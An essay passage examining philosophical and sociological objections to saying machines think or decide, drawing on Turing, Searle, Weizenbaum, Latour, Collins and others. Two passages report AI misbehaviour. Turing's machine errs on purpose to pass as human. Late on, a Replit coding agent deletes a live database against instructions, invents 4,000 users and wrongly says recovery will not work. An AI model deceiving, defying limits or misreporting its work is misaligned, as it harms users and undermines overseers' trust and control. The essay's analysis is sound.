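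The argument that many small delegations add up to a loss of human control would gain support if governments that drew more of their revenue from AI companies began to neglect voters more than similar governments did. It would also gain support if companies that kept real human review steadily lost ground to companies that dropped it, or if faulty systems stayed in use after courts and parliaments had ruled against them. It would lose support if elections kept changing policy as much as before despite a sharp fall in labour's share of income, or if people kept finding work that machines depended on.

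The cases so far give a rough baseline for how long corrections take, from three months for Amsterdam's pilot to more than six years for the Dutch childcare model. It would be a warning if corrections took longer as agencies automated more, or if an agency could not manage without its software. An agency could test whether it can by having staff process a sample of claims by hand once a year.

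## Philosophical objections to replacing the question of machine thought

A bank can choose whether to use a scoring program without settling whether the program thinks. It can ask instead how often the scores are right, who checks them and what happens to a customer whose score is wrong. Some philosophers object that these questions leave out something institutions need to know. Others doubt that anyone can fully avoid the original question, because words such as "decide" and "competent" may already imply something about minds.

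### Turing's game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the most famous substitution of this kind. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from the question "Can machines think?" and saw that it called for definitions. If the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he found absurd. He proposed a game instead:

1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two, who go by the labels X and Y.
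2. The interrogator tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to prevent one.
3. A machine takes over the man's part.

Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. If the interrogator is wrong in 30 games out of 100 with the man, a machine that also causes about 30 mistakes does well. The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance, and the questions can be about anything. In one sample exchange, a player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

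Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. Machines took longer than that to reach this level. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a human character. The participants took the model for the human 73% of the time.

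Turing admitted that he could not drop the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute. He defended the game by pointing to oral examinations, which teachers already used to find out whether a student understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". The computer scientists who want job candidates to explain their proofs at a blackboard use the same method. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, so he was thinking about partly understood systems from the start.

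### What the game measures

Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds no textual evidence that Turing meant the imitation game as an operational definition of thinking, though many readers have taken it for one. An operational definition defines a thing by the procedure for detecting it, as if temperature were whatever a thermometer shows. Turing claimed only to offer a "criterion", and he later denied that he wanted to give a definition. He also accepted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and lose the game for that reason.

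Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Turing's test is very close to an operational definition, whatever Turing said about it. But he thinks its main purpose was to make mechanical thought seem possible, so that others could develop a theory of it. Part of the evidence is a computer analysis of about 185,000 words of Turing's writing, in which "test" and "example" were the terms closest in use to "definition". That is a small sample for such an analysis, and similar usage is weak evidence of what Turing meant in one paper.

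Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, sees three flaws in reading Turing's imitation game as a test of the machine's behaviour. First, the game records whether the interrogator makes a mistake, which would be a poor way to test a machine because the interrogator might be gullible. Second, someone who only wanted to test behaviour could set the machine some problems, with no need for a hidden rival or deception. Third, in a 1948 report Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", which people apply partly because of their own outlook and training. Proudfoot concludes that Turing thought intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, roughly as some philosophers think colour or beauty does.

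If Proudfoot is right, institutions should not copy Turing's game, even if they copy his decision to change the question. A bank needs to know whether its scores are accurate, and a clerk's impression of them is no guide to that. Turing wrote in his 1948 report that people are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. A program may therefore impress the clerk more because he cannot follow it, whether or not its scores are accurate.

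### Reliability in place of thought

Dennett (2015) applied the operational approach to delegation in *The Singularity*, a short essay for the website Edge. He discussed medical uses of Watson, IBM's question-answering system, and wrote that whether it thinks or is conscious is "beside the point". If it diagnoses better than human experts, he argued, doctors have a moral duty to use its results, and a doctor who defies it invites a malpractice suit. Hospitals reason the same way when they adopt a mammography model because it did well in a large trial.

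Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing the drudgery of thought to machines, provided that people do not delude themselves about the machines and keep up their own skills. The first condition is hard to meet, because people credit machines with more understanding than they have and then trust them with work they were not designed to do. Dennett thought the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

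His confidence in good machines is consistent with his fear of bad ones if machines are given only as much authority as their tested reliability justifies. A hospital following that principle could let a model choose which mammograms get a second reader, because researchers have tested that use in a trial, but refuse to let it clear women without any human reader.

### The Chinese room

John Searle argued that no quantity of good answers could show that a program understands anything. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took as his example some programs from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person who hears this knows that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it, and the programs could give such answers too. Searle imagined doing a program's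 work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions.
2. A rulebook in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others. He can recognise the symbols only by their shapes.
3. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

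Searle imagines himself following a program's rules to answer written questions in Chinese so well that his answers pass for a native speaker's. He would still not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

According to the "systems reply", the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors, and he would still understand no Chinese even though he contained the entire system. Defenders can say that a second process now runs inside him and that its understanding is not his. Searle finds this incredible, since that process has only rules about which symbol follows which, and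 nothing that links the word for hamburger to any hamburger. He adds that the systems reply assumes what it has to prove, because its only evidence is the quality of the answers.

Searle is right that good answers do not by themselves prove understanding. But his argument also requires that a man who carries out a process must share any understanding it produces, and he relies mostly on how absurd the alternative sounds to support this claim. Intuition is a weak guide here because a rulebook good enough for open conversation would be far too long for anyone to memorise, so nobody has any experience of what a man who had memorised it would be like.

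### Whether delegation depends on understanding

Searle had no objection to what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and his argument is no reason for a hospital to give up its software. Suppose a radiologist reads scans in one room of a hospital, and a man who knows no medicine reads them in another by following a rulebook. If the two always give the same answers, a patient will get the same treatment whoever reads her scan, and her health does not depend on whether the man understands it.

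In practice the hospital never knows that the answers will always match, because it has compared the rooms on a limited number of scans. It must guess how the second room will handle an unusual scan. The same guess is easier to make about the radiologist, because someone who understands what a tumour is can probably cope with an odd image. A doctor's understanding would also have prevented the mistake a neural network made about pneumonia patients with asthma.

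Recent work on language models suggests that this guess is harder to make about machines. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in familiar ways. A student who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally use it, but one model they tested explained one correctly and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Newer models may no longer make that mistake, but the reasoning about exams still applies, and it weakens Turing's comparison with oral examinations. A hospital should therefore test a model on the work it will do, including rare cases, and give little weight to its marks in a medical licensing exam.

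Understanding in this sense depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another, which researchers can measure. Searle was asking about a further kind of understanding, which he thought a machine could lack even if it succeeded at every task. A patient's diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the machine has this further understanding, but whether people owe the machine anything could. Some philosophers think it also affects whether a machine should judge people at all.

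### Decisions that need someone who cares

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became a critic of his own field after seeing how people reacted to ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. If a user made a remark about "everybody", it might ask who in particular they were thinking of. Weizenbaum was startled at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

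In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. According to a summary of the book by the SSRC, an American research council, deciding is a calculation that someone could program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take emotions into account and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. In a passage quoted by Berry in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may sometimes make correct ones, but objects that they do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

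He also worried about programs that nobody understands. In 1972, long before Matthias wrote about the responsibility gap, he warned that humans were no longer responsible for "what the machine says", which left no basis for challenging it. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on his ideas, *What computers shouldn’t do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move.

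This second worry is easier to answer. Weizenbaum himself thought even huge systems could be understood if they were models of robust theories. The law can also give people grounds to challenge a decision. The EU's highest court, for example, required an explanation for a refused phone contract.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that existing systems are very good at reckoning, which includes calculation and the detection of patterns, but lack judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right. Suppose a loan file gives the customer's age as 7 and says she has held her job for 12 years. A clerk with judgement would stop, because he takes the file to be about a real woman and the two entries cannot both be true of her. A program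 that can only reckon would return a score unless somebody had added a check. Smith was happy for such systems to do work that needs only reckoning, but he feared that people would also rely on them for work that needs judgement.

But programmers can add a check on ages, and a current language model would probably detect the contradiction without one. Each such improvement removes a difference that the bank could observe, but leaves open whether the machine cares about the woman in the file. Even in people, caring is not enough to ensure good decisions. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city presumably cared about their cases, and most of them still did worse than the program.

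### Robbins on evaluative outputs

Scott Robbins, who studies the ethics of technology, proposes a rule that institutions could apply. Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn’t do*, argues that they should not delegate evaluations, such as a finding that someone is suspicious or deserving. He gives four reasons:

- Nobody can measure how effective a machine is at evaluating.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
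- A machine that evaluates could change people's values.
- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot supply them.

He would restrict machines to descriptions. In a talk abstract published by Science of Intelligence, he explains that evaluative words also express how the world ought to be, so a person should always decide how to use them. In an interview with Delta the week after the childcare benefit scandal brought down the Dutch government, he concluded that machines should not make decisions that require an explanation, such as an accusation of fraud.

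The rule suits mammograms, because "cancer" describes a condition that further tests can confirm. It is harder to apply to loans. A forecast that 8% of borrowers like this customer will default is a description, and the bank can check it against what borrowers do. Refusing her is an evaluation, but the manager arguably made it when he set the cutoff at 580, and the program only applies it. Robbins's rule might therefore let the bank automate every refusal as long as a person chose the cutoff, which is probably more than he wants to allow. The rule counts more clearly against Australia's aged-care tool, which recommends how much help a person should get. Part of its formula came from fitting equations to data, so no official chose how it would treat someone with a particular mix of problems.

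His point about measurement applies to people too, since nobody can measure how well a judge evaluates what an offender deserves. People ask the judge for her reasons instead. Language models can now write out reasons too, but those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its result. A judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones either, but she has to defend them on appeal, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case.

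### A right to a human decision

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that people lose something even when an AI system reaches the same decision an expert would have. A man facing life in prison deserves a decision from someone who grasps what it will do to him and takes responsibility for it. An official who merely reports the machine's result does not do this, and the power to override that result helps little if officials seldom use it. Susienka thinks AI systems cannot do this either, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. She supports a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones.

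Her opponents argue that the principles behind a supposed right to a human decision really support a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Cox (2026) calls this the Better Decision Argument in *Hardwiring Hercules?*. Woods, in *Robophobia*, adds that bias against machines harms people, and that rejecting self-driving cars merely because they cause one fatal accident would be a mistake.

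Suppose a court's judges needlessly jail 60 of every 1,000 defendants and a program would needlessly jail 50. Keeping the judges gives all 1,000 people a human decision, but ten more of them are needlessly jailed. Susienka does not say how to weigh the human decision against the extra jailings, and those ten people would surely prefer the program. Her argument is stronger for sentencing, where no later event shows which sentence was correct, so nobody can establish that the machine decides better.

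Institutions also settle many matters by rule, without anyone bearing any moral weight. Dutch agencies were processing traffic fines by computer decades ago, and a speeding driver seems to lose nothing by this. The legislature chose, in Weizenbaum's sense, when it wrote the rule. Adding an official who must follow fixed rules may change nothing. Turing described the human "computers" of his day, who calculated by hand, as following fixed rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". Australia's assessment delegates are in much the same position when they approve a level of care. On paper, the applicant gets a human decision, but without the judgement Weizenbaum wanted or the recognition Susienka wants.

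This reply does not answer another of Susienka's arguments, which draws on Norman Spaulding's claim that, in a free society, any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether people should follow it. Staff who apply a rule may come to doubt it, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. Even someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has a reason to keep staff in contact with the people the rule affects.

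### Words that assume a mind

Dennett's own essay shows how hard it is to stop asking whether machines think. He says it is beside the point whether Watson thinks, yet he describes the danger as handing control to "artificial agents that can't think", and their inability to think should not worry him if thinking is irrelevant. He also calls machines clueless and warns people not to credit them with understanding.

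He could reply that these words are shorthand. A clueless machine would then be one that handles familiar cases well but fails on others without warning. Its authority would exceed its competence if it decided cases on which nobody had shown it to be reliable. These definitions require a standard of correctness but not a theory of mind. Doctors have such a standard for cancer, but people disagree about the standard for a prison sentence or a level of home care, so an argument over whether a machine is competent may be about values rather than minds.

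In *Nano-Intentionality*, an essay in the same Edge series, Fitch (2015) openly denies that machines think, a position Dennett's wording suggests. Fitch argues that thought depends on living cells' ability to rearrange themselves in response to events, which silicon chips lack. In Fitch's view, what a computer processes has meaning only for the people who interpret it. When people forget this, they hand over responsibilities that call for understanding, so the first step towards avoiding a catastrophe is to accept that "machines don't think".

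The biological argument is disputable, because training changes a learned model's weights even though the chip keeps its shape. Robodebt also counts against Fitch's diagnosis. Nobody imagined that dividing a year's pay by 26 involved thought, yet officials let that calculation generate hundreds of thousands of debts. Talk of thinking machines also does not have to make people careless. Levi (2015), in *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think*, grants that machines think in the limited sense of sorting, matching and solving certain problems, but still holds people responsible for the values built into them and for the consequences.

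The word "decision" causes more practical trouble. In *Pintarich*, an Australian case about a tax letter, the majority held that a decision requires a mental process, which would mean that a program acting alone never decides anything. Defining a decision by its effects avoids this result, and the EU's highest court came close to that definition in its SCHUFA ruling.

A definition by effects carries a different risk. People who say that a machine decided a case may also assume that it considered the case or can take the blame. Air Canada tried to benefit from this kind of confusion when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

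People say that a ministry decided something and expect it to answer for the decision, though few believe that a ministry has a mind. But a ministry employs people who can understand a judge's question and reply to it, so even if a program it uses understands nothing, someone in the institution must. Dozens of Australian Acts treat a program's output as the agency head's own decision. Someone who objects then has an official to challenge, and no court has to rule on whether the program decided anything.

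## Sociological objections to speaking of decisions handed to machines

Some laws name an official as the author of a program's decisions, but some sociologists complain that everyday talk about machines hides the people involved. In "We hand decisions to machines", the word "we" hides the difference between the ministers and officials who handed over the Robodebt decisions and the shop worker they were deciding about, who received a false demand. The sentence also leaves out the people who built the program and those whose daily work keeps it usable.

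The word "hand" also suggests that somebody made a choice at a particular moment. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting for a future and drifting into it through inertia or procedure. Ji applies it to people's life choices, but institutions can drift too. At a bank where the clerk accepts nearly every score a program produces, nobody may ever have decided to give the program that much authority.

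These critics do not share a theory. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) describe recent social science on generative AI as vast and fragmented, and the older writers disagree about whether people and machines differ in kind.

### Drawing the line between human and machine

In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), the British sociologist Steve Woolgar surveyed discussions of AI and "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He asked how people came to separate human behaviour from artificial intelligence, rather than whether machines were intelligent. The discussions differed widely on how far AI had come, and they relied on flexible meanings of "intelligence" and "expertise". For example, whether someone thinks machines have been intelligent for decades or have barely started can depend on whether they count arithmetic as intelligence or require common sense.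 Woolgar suggested that sociologists might use AI to re-examine their basic assumption that human behaviour is uniquely social. In later work that Vinkhuyzen and Whalen quote, he described debates about machines as the reverse side of debates about "the capacity, ability, and moral entitlements of humans".

Amsterdam's fraud model shows why it matters whether people and machines are treated as different kinds of decision-maker. The city tested the model and its caseworkers for the same biases, and for that purpose it treated both as classifiers. When it acted on the results, it treated them differently and stopped only the model.

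Describing this as delegation, with the city taking a decision back from a machine, hides the stricter standard the city applied to the machine, although bias was not its only reason for stopping. Answering Woolgar's question would not settle which standard was right, because describing how people draw a line does not show where they should draw it.

### The repairs that make a machine look competent

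Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that machines can stand in for people as long as the people around them help out or overlook the mistakes. One of his examples was the pocket calculator. To convert a man's height of 5 feet 9 inches to centimetres, someone works out that it is 69 inches, enters 69 × 2.54 and reads 175.26. She then says "175", because nobody knows a man's height to a tenth of a millimetre. The calculator did only the multiplication, but she will probably say that it converted his height. *The Rat Trap* (2016), a blog post about data-analysis software, gives Collins's name for this habit, "Repair, Attribution and all That". Users repair a tool's shortcomings and then attribute to the tool an ability that was partly theirs.

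Before Robodebt, comparing tax records with reported income seemed a sound way to find overpayments partly because officers threw out the bad matches. On Collins's view, the department's main change in 2015 was to remove the people who had been correcting the results of this matching, although it appeared to be giving a machine a new task.

The repair work passed to the welfare recipients, who did it without pay, so counting only the officers' hours overstates what the automation saved. But Collins's account does not cover everything that went wrong, since officials also had legal advice that averaging did not fit the law.

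Collins did not object to the word "delegate" itself. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and Kusch asked which actions people can delegate, and separated two kinds. A golf swing is meant to be the same each time, so a machine can mimic it. A love letter has to vary with the people and the occasion, so they thought a machine could not write one. The example is dated now that people have Claude write to their partners, but some of those people later complained that the message "wasn't me", which is close to what Collins and Kusch would have expected.

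### The people behind a learned model

Language models forced Collins to revise his argument, and in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) he accepts that they come closer than any earlier AI to human socialisation, the process by which people absorb the ways of a group. They learn from what people have written, and in principle they can keep up as language changes. But in his view they lack a childhood. A small child hears a few trusted people call the same object by the same name every day, and Collins speculates that this is how she first learns what truth is. A model starts instead with the internet, where every opinion is available and the fringe is often the most active.

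Companies try to make up for this afterwards by paying people to rate and label text. Collins cites a *Time* report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to a firm in Kenya, whose workers labelled the toxic ones. Programs that recognise pictures also learn from human labels, and Collins quotes the computer scientist Alan Blackwell, who wrote that their performance "appears human because it is human".

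Medsker and Virmani add that this labour continues after a product's launch. Annotators, moderators and junior operators correct errors, and the company presents the result as the system's own reliability. When these workers report a mistake, the company treats the report as training data rather than as a professional's judgement. The workers lose the credit for failures they prevented, whereas the moral crumple zone concerns who takes the blame after a failure.

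Hidden labour does not prove that a model lacks ability. A surgeon also learned from teachers who corrected her, but she performs her operations herself. The labour matters more to questions about pay and about whose judgement the model has absorbed. Amsterdam could remove nationality from its model's inputs far more easily than it could remove earlier investigators' opinions from what the model had learned.

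### One name for many systems

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects to speaking of "AI" as a single thing. *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (Suchman, 2023) asks how people came to treat it as one, even while they argue about it. She accepts that the techniques exist and are spreading, but argues that critics who warn about "AI" reinforce the belief that there is one powerful thing to worry about, and that this belief helps attract further investment. In a passage that Downes quotes, she writes that the term has a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", because people who are unsure what it refers to assume that others know.

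The term "artificial intelligence" has long been vague. According to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, it was a marketing term from the start. The organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College needed a name that would unite their varied problems and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distance themselves from the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his field of cybernetics.

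Uber's suspensions of drivers show how a single term can affect what a law covers. The regulator's case depended on particulars, such as which driving patterns led to a block and whether any person had looked at the file. Article 22 of the GDPR suits this approach because it covers any software, whereas the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that count as "AI". If a fixed rule and a learned model closed the same accounts, the Act might cover only the model, though the drivers would lose the same income either way.

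Legislators do need general terms, and learned models share some weaknesses, such as failing on unusual cases without warning. "Machine" is hardly more precise than "AI", since dividing a salary by 26, as Robodebt did, has little in common with a neural network that reads mammograms. Robodebt's calculation and Uber's software share a position in an institution. A category based on that position is less open to Suchman's objection than one based on the technology.

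### Delegation to a door closer

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist and philosopher, used "delegation" so broadly that handing decisions to computers is not a special case. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour 1992) starts with a door in Paris. Without a door, anyone entering a walled building would have to knock a hole in the wall and rebuild it afterwards. A hinge reduces that work to a gentle push. Latour calls this change delegation, and he measures it by imagining what people would have to do if the object were missing. By this test, the work delegated in the Swedish mammography trial was roughly 48,000 readings, since radiologists working with Transpara made about that many fewer than those working without it.

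People forget to close doors, however, so the building's owner has several options:

- He can train every visitor, which seldom works.
- He can hire a porter. Only one person then needs discipline, but a porter who has been reliable for two months can still fail the next day.
- He can fit a strong spring. It never sleeps, but it slams, so visitors have to learn to pass through quickly.
- He can fit a hydraulic closer, which shuts the door gently using energy stored from each visitor's push.

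One drawback of the last option is that Latour's grandmother and young nephews could not push the door hard enough to get in. Every object that takes over a duty requires certain behaviour of its users, which Latour calls "prescription". A speed bump, for example, makes drivers slow down whether or not they respect the law.

Latour concludes that sociologists should stop sorting the world into humans and things, and should follow the whole chain along which work and skill pass between them. His claim concerns the part objects play in social life. The editors who introduce a reprint of his text explain that the claim does not mean machines think like people or decide how to act.

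The Dutch childcare affair suits this method well. Following the chain leads beyond the risk model to the unexplained files, the lost documents and the judges who accepted the all-or-nothing rule. Someone who asks only what officials delegated to the model would miss these. The chain as a whole required parents to keep every receipt, and it shut out those who didn't, much as the door-closer shut out Latour's grandmother.

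The method is less helpful when somebody has to answer for the result. Lilley's *The “Human-Machine” Schism in STS* (science and technology studies) compares Latour's school with Collins. Latour's followers see a software failure as the breakdown of a network of technicians, salespeople, parts, routines and regulators, which suggests spreading accountability across the network. Collins insists that only humans are moral agents, so they must supervise the machines and answer for them. He also fears that treating technology as beyond anyone's control leaves it to whichever groups are already dominant. The Dutch inquiry in effect combined the two views by following the chain a long way but blaming only people and institutions, which can answer questions and change what they do.

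### Large models as markets and bureaucracies

More recently, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that it is a mistake to see large AI models mainly as intelligent agents. They liken the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any member understands. A baker who buys flour does not need to know about the harvest, the fuel or the freight, because the price compresses all of that into one number. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of human writing. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

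Compressing information always loses some of it, and the loss can be dangerous. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building up. Compression can also favour one group over another. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allows up to 3% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator buys one load with 1% dirt at the top price and an equal load with 5% at a lower price. He mixes them, gets 3%, and sells everything as top grade. The farmer with the cleaner grain earns nothing extra. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical.

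The comparison therefore implies that power will go to whoever sets the categories, that the losers will struggle to describe what is happening to them, and that protections will not arise on their own. Farrell and colleagues point out that libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators came from long efforts by people inside and outside the industries concerned.

Australia's aged-care tool is far smaller than a language model, but it also reduces a complicated life to a few categories, and the prediction fits. People with motor neurone disease eventually got their own priority pathway, but an applicant with an unusual mix of ordinary problems has no diagnosis to campaign around. Saying that the government delegated the decision to an algorithm is true in both cases, but it does not explain why only the people with motor neurone disease got relief.

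Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders rely on a model's summaries instead, subordinates can shape the documents it summarizes. Farrell and Shalizi therefore do not expect the models simply to strengthen the people at the top.

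The comparison of models to markets and bureaucracies is weakest on ownership. Prices come from the choices of many buyers and sellers, and no company owns the whole market, whereas one company can own a model and change its hidden instructions in an afternoon. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that ownership is centralised, but this makes a model more like a market whose owner can rewrite the prices. A bureaucracy also consists of people who may object to an order. A model can take a one-line request from a customer and work on it alone for days, which neither a market nor a ministry does.

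### Agents that choose their own steps

That last difference has grown since 2025. Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and expected them to do worst in situations rare or missing in their training data. Shalizi (2025) called them "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". But nobody could have retrieved the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because it did not exist until OpenAI's models produced it. The staff who directed Axiom's agents could not have chosen each step the agents took. It is hard to see how the relations between authors, raters and users could alone explain the new proofs.

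Agents also make harmful choices that nobody specified. Medsker and Virmani describe Jason Lemkin's 12-day trial of Replit's coding agent in 2025. On the ninth day, despite instructions to leave the live data alone, the agent erased a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It also created over 4,000 fictitious users. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent said this would not work, but he then recovered it by hand.

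Medsker and Virmani answer, as many sociologists probably would, that people had granted the agent access to the live database and had relied on a written instruction when they could have withdrawn the access. After the event, Replit's chief executive promised to separate test data from live data. Their answer explains why the agent could do so much damage and identifies who should have prevented it, but it does not explain why the agent invented 4,000 users, which no one had asked for or foreseen. Explaining that requires studying the agent's behaviour as well as the people around it. In *Social science can no longer ignore the social actions of intelligent machines*, Tsvetkova (2024) urges her colleagues to take up such work, while also stressing how much their creators' culture shapes the machines.

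The sociologists could make a similar argument about mathematics, since the new proofs depend on centuries of published work and on a proof checker that people built. The Yang–Mills committee's complaint about missing credit is the sort of objection they would raise. They have a good case about credit but a weaker one about the proofs themselves, because a full list of contributors would not contain the missing steps.

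In 2024 a referee told Collins that a newer version of ChatGPT no longer made the mistakes he described. Collins replied that better performance was not enough, and that he wanted to know what mechanism had removed the errors. If he turned out to be wrong, he wrote, everyone would have learned something, as they did from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster but helped to show that computers play chess differently from people. This attitude is reasonable for a scholar, but a hospital or a bank often has to decide before anyone knows the mechanism, and may have only test results to go on.

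The new agents pose the smallest problem for Latour, who called it a "bizarre idea" that society might consist of human relations alone. They pose a larger one for Collins, and for Farrell and colleagues, who attribute a model's success mostly to the people behind it.

The sociological view that human repair explains much of the agents' competence can be partly tested. A company could record how many hours people spend directing, rating and correcting its agents for every hundred hours' worth of work the agents complete. If that figure fell from 50 to 5 while the tasks grew longer and the results stayed as good, human repair would explain much less of the agents' competence than before. The count would have to include work shifted outside the company, such as an evening a customer spends proving that a bill was wrong.
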